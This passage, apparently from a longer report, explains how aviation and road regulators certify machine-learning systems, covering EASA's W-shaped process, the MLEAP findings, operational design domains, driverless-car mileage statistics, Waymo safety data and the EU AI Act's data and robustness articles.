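Aviation regulators have long certified safety-critical software. Engineers usually divide a system's requirements into smaller ones until programmers can write and test code for each. This works poorly for neural networks because their behaviour is learned from data, and nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

Between 2019 and 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ran two projects on this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autopilot software. The projects used a landing guidance system and a system for spotting other aircraft as examples. The main result was the W-shaped process, which EASA expected to be a key enabler for approving machine learning in safety-critical uses. It extends the usual V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. As Cima, Cluzeau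 and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe it, developers

1. set requirements for the whole system, as for any aircraft equipment;
2. collect and label data that match the requirements;
3. choose performance measures, candidate models and tools;
4. train the candidates and select one;
5. test that model on separate data, to learn how well it generalises and where it fails;
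6. convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware;
7. check the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy;
8. check independently that they used the data correctly and that the data are complete and representative;
9. verify the whole system against its requirements.

Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test data only under careful control, because doing so can invalidate the guarantee. For the same reason, the bound rose from $3/n$ to $7.6/n$ when a developer kept the best of 100 models.

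A guarantee covers only the model that the developer tested, so it may not hold after the model is converted for deployment, for example by rounding its weights to fit a smaller chip. If the original and converted models agree on 3,000 random inputs, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most 0.1% of such inputs, and the conversion adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. This check needs no labels, but the inputs must be like those the deployed system receives.

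EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) lists objectives under which applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees" to support the safety case and then check the anticipated generalisation bounds on test data. That check can reveal a faulty bound, but if the test data come from the same source as the training data, it can't reveal a performance gap caused by differences between the training data and deployment conditions. The guarantee therefore also depends on the data being representative of those conditions.

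### The operational design domain

In aviation, representative data means data that represents the operational design domain (ODD), the written list of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a system that finds damage in photographs of aircraft, the ODD might include indoor and outdoor pictures within certain limits of lighting and blur.

An operational design domain (ODD) limits which conditions can occur but not how often each one does, and an error rate depends on both. An ODD of "adults aged 18 to 90" would cover the patients of both clinics, yet the model's error rate is 3.8% at one and 11% at the other. A developer can avoid this by guaranteeing a maximum error rate for each condition separately, which also limits the error rate for any mixture of them.

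The difficulty is that ten parameters with five levels each give almost 10 million combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in each combination, at about 300 error-free tests apiece, would take 2.9 billion tests. A developer could instead test every pair of levels from different parameters, of which there are only 1,125, but that would miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet runway and worn markings. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes its own method.

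The system also has to recognise when it has left the ODD. Cima and colleagues call for run-time monitoring because, they say, performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if inputs fit the distribution identified during development. A monitor can compare measurable conditions, such as brightness, with the ODD and run an out-of-distribution detector.

The cases a monitor misses can account for much of the remaining risk. Suppose that 1% of images fall outside the ODD and the monitor catches 75% of them. If the system fails on half of the images that slip through, those failures make up 0.125% of all images. A system that fails on 0.1% of the images inside its ODD would have more failures outside the ODD than inside it. Monitoring the inputs also can't detect concept shift, such as a change in an airline's definition of reportable damage.

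### What MLEAP found

EASA then commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find out whether existing tools could supply the evidence it wanted. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the project from 2022 to 2024. They studied three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs, and helping drones avoid collisions.

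In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. No tool they tested could isolate even a subset of those factors, and every method needed expert interpretation. Their tests on speech data gave no useful results. This is understandable, because no one can tell what is missing from a data set without a list or another sample to compare it with. Belkacem and colleagues recommend using the ODD to specify what data to collect, and the trained model's errors to find where the data need improvement.

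The generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks were precise enough to give some confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but those for deep networks were inconclusive. Belkacem and colleagues therefore advise developers to add statistical tests, simulations and conformal prediction. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so developers who rely on them could choose the worse model.

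An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Belkacem and colleagues ask how the errors of a 95% accurate system are distributed. If lightning strikes caused 5% of the damage in a test set, a detector could miss all the lightning damage and still find 95% of the total.

Most robustness properties that developers can verify today are local, like the certified radius, except in some systems with few inputs. The collision-avoidance task is a promising candidate for verifying broader properties because the network only has to reproduce existing tables that specify the right output for each combination of inputs, whereas no such table exists for photographs of damage.

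### EASA's proposed rules

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. Its first notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, EASA (2026) dates to 10 November 2025. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to

- define the operational domain of each AI system;
- ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions of use;
- keep the data sets independent of one another and their origins traceable;
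- set measurable performance indicators and monitor the system in service for deviations.

The proposal would bar certified systems from learning in operation. Developers would have to train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled process, so that the evidence always refers to a known model. The proposal would also initially limit how safety-critical an AI system may be.

These are not yet binding requirements. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision on the proposal for 2027. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The plan scheduled that proposal for the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA (2026) has also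 released draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

### Counting miles

Road testing depends less on a list of conditions, because cars on public roads encounter whatever happens there. But learning about rare events takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to compare their safety with that of American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

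| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row allows a 20% chance that the test fails to detect the improvement.)

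The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the $3/n$ rule, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone before the public starts using the cars.

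The calculation assumes that the death rate stays the same. Suppose a company replaces its software after every 20 million miles. If a version causes no deaths in its 20 million miles, the upper limit on its death rate is about 15 per 100 million miles, 14 times the human rate. Adding miles from earlier versions tightens the limit only if the new version is no more dangerous than the old ones, and the old miles can't establish that. The same problem arises when the cars enter new territory. If they have never driven in snow, even a billion miles on dry roads provide no data on driving in snow.

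The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles in four US cities with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths were 85% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. This is strong evidence of a large safety benefit, though it applies to the streets and software of that period. The comparison left out freeways, which Waymo opened to public passengers in November 2025.

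The data on deaths alone are much weaker. By September 2025 Waymo had covered 127 million driverless miles. At Kalra and Paddock's death rate for human drivers, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 25% chance of no deaths.

The count also depends on the definition, so a guarantee about deaths has to specify whether it covers every death in a crash involving the system's cars or only deaths that the cars caused. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. That death counts under the first definition but not the second.

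### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. They are therefore judged against the deployment population $Q$ rather than the source they came from.

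Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its environment, and protect it against attacks such as deliberately altered inputs. If a system keeps learning in use, they must limit the risk that it trains on its own biased outputs.

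Neither article sets an error rate, a confidence level or a test of representativeness. The Act leaves most of that detail to technical standards, and delays in writing them are one reason for postponing the requirements. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

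The two articles do not apply directly to aircraft. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the chapter of the Act that contains them, so that aviation rules can impose corresponding requirements.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The case for statistical guarantees in certification is that the alternatives leave more unknown about a system's reliability. Checking the development process can show that engineers worked carefully, but not how often their network fails. A stated error rate with a confidence level lets a regulator compare systems, and later data can show that the rate was wrong.

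A statistical guarantee does not need a complete list of conditions, because a random sample of actual use includes conditions that nobody thought of, in proportion to how often they occur. The sample can also be used to estimate what it missed. I. J. Good developed a method for this from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next trip brings a new kind of incident is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips. If 50 kinds of incident occurred once each in a million trips, the chance is about 1 in 20,000.

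The objection is that the future may not resemble the sample, and Zhou's argument against simulating changes in advance applies here too. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how familiar events can combine into an unfamiliar one. Waymo's cars could handle traffic lights without power, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what the cars had detected. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for replies blocked the streets. Trips past one broken light at a time would not have revealed this backlog.

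Statistical testing alone also can't show that a system meets the failure rates aviation requires. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing for this would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead combine components they expect to fail independently. If two such components each fail once in 1,000 flights, both should fail on the same flight once in a million flights.

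Distribution shift can undermine that independence. Suppose both components are neural networks trained on clear-weather images, and they fail only in fog. Fog affects 1% of flights, and in fog each component fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each still fails once in 1,000 flights overall, but both fail together once in 10,000 flights, which is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence across all flights. Tests in clear weather would not reveal the problem. A backup that works on a different principle, such as radar, is less likely to fail in the same conditions.

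This is a reason to use statistical guarantees for conditions that developers can sample, and to limit how much depends on the system in other conditions. EASA already applies this logic to AI tools. If an inspector fully and independently checks every result of a damage detector, the detector may not need qualification. If an airline relies on the results without such checks, EASA expects the detector to be qualified to a level that matches the risk.
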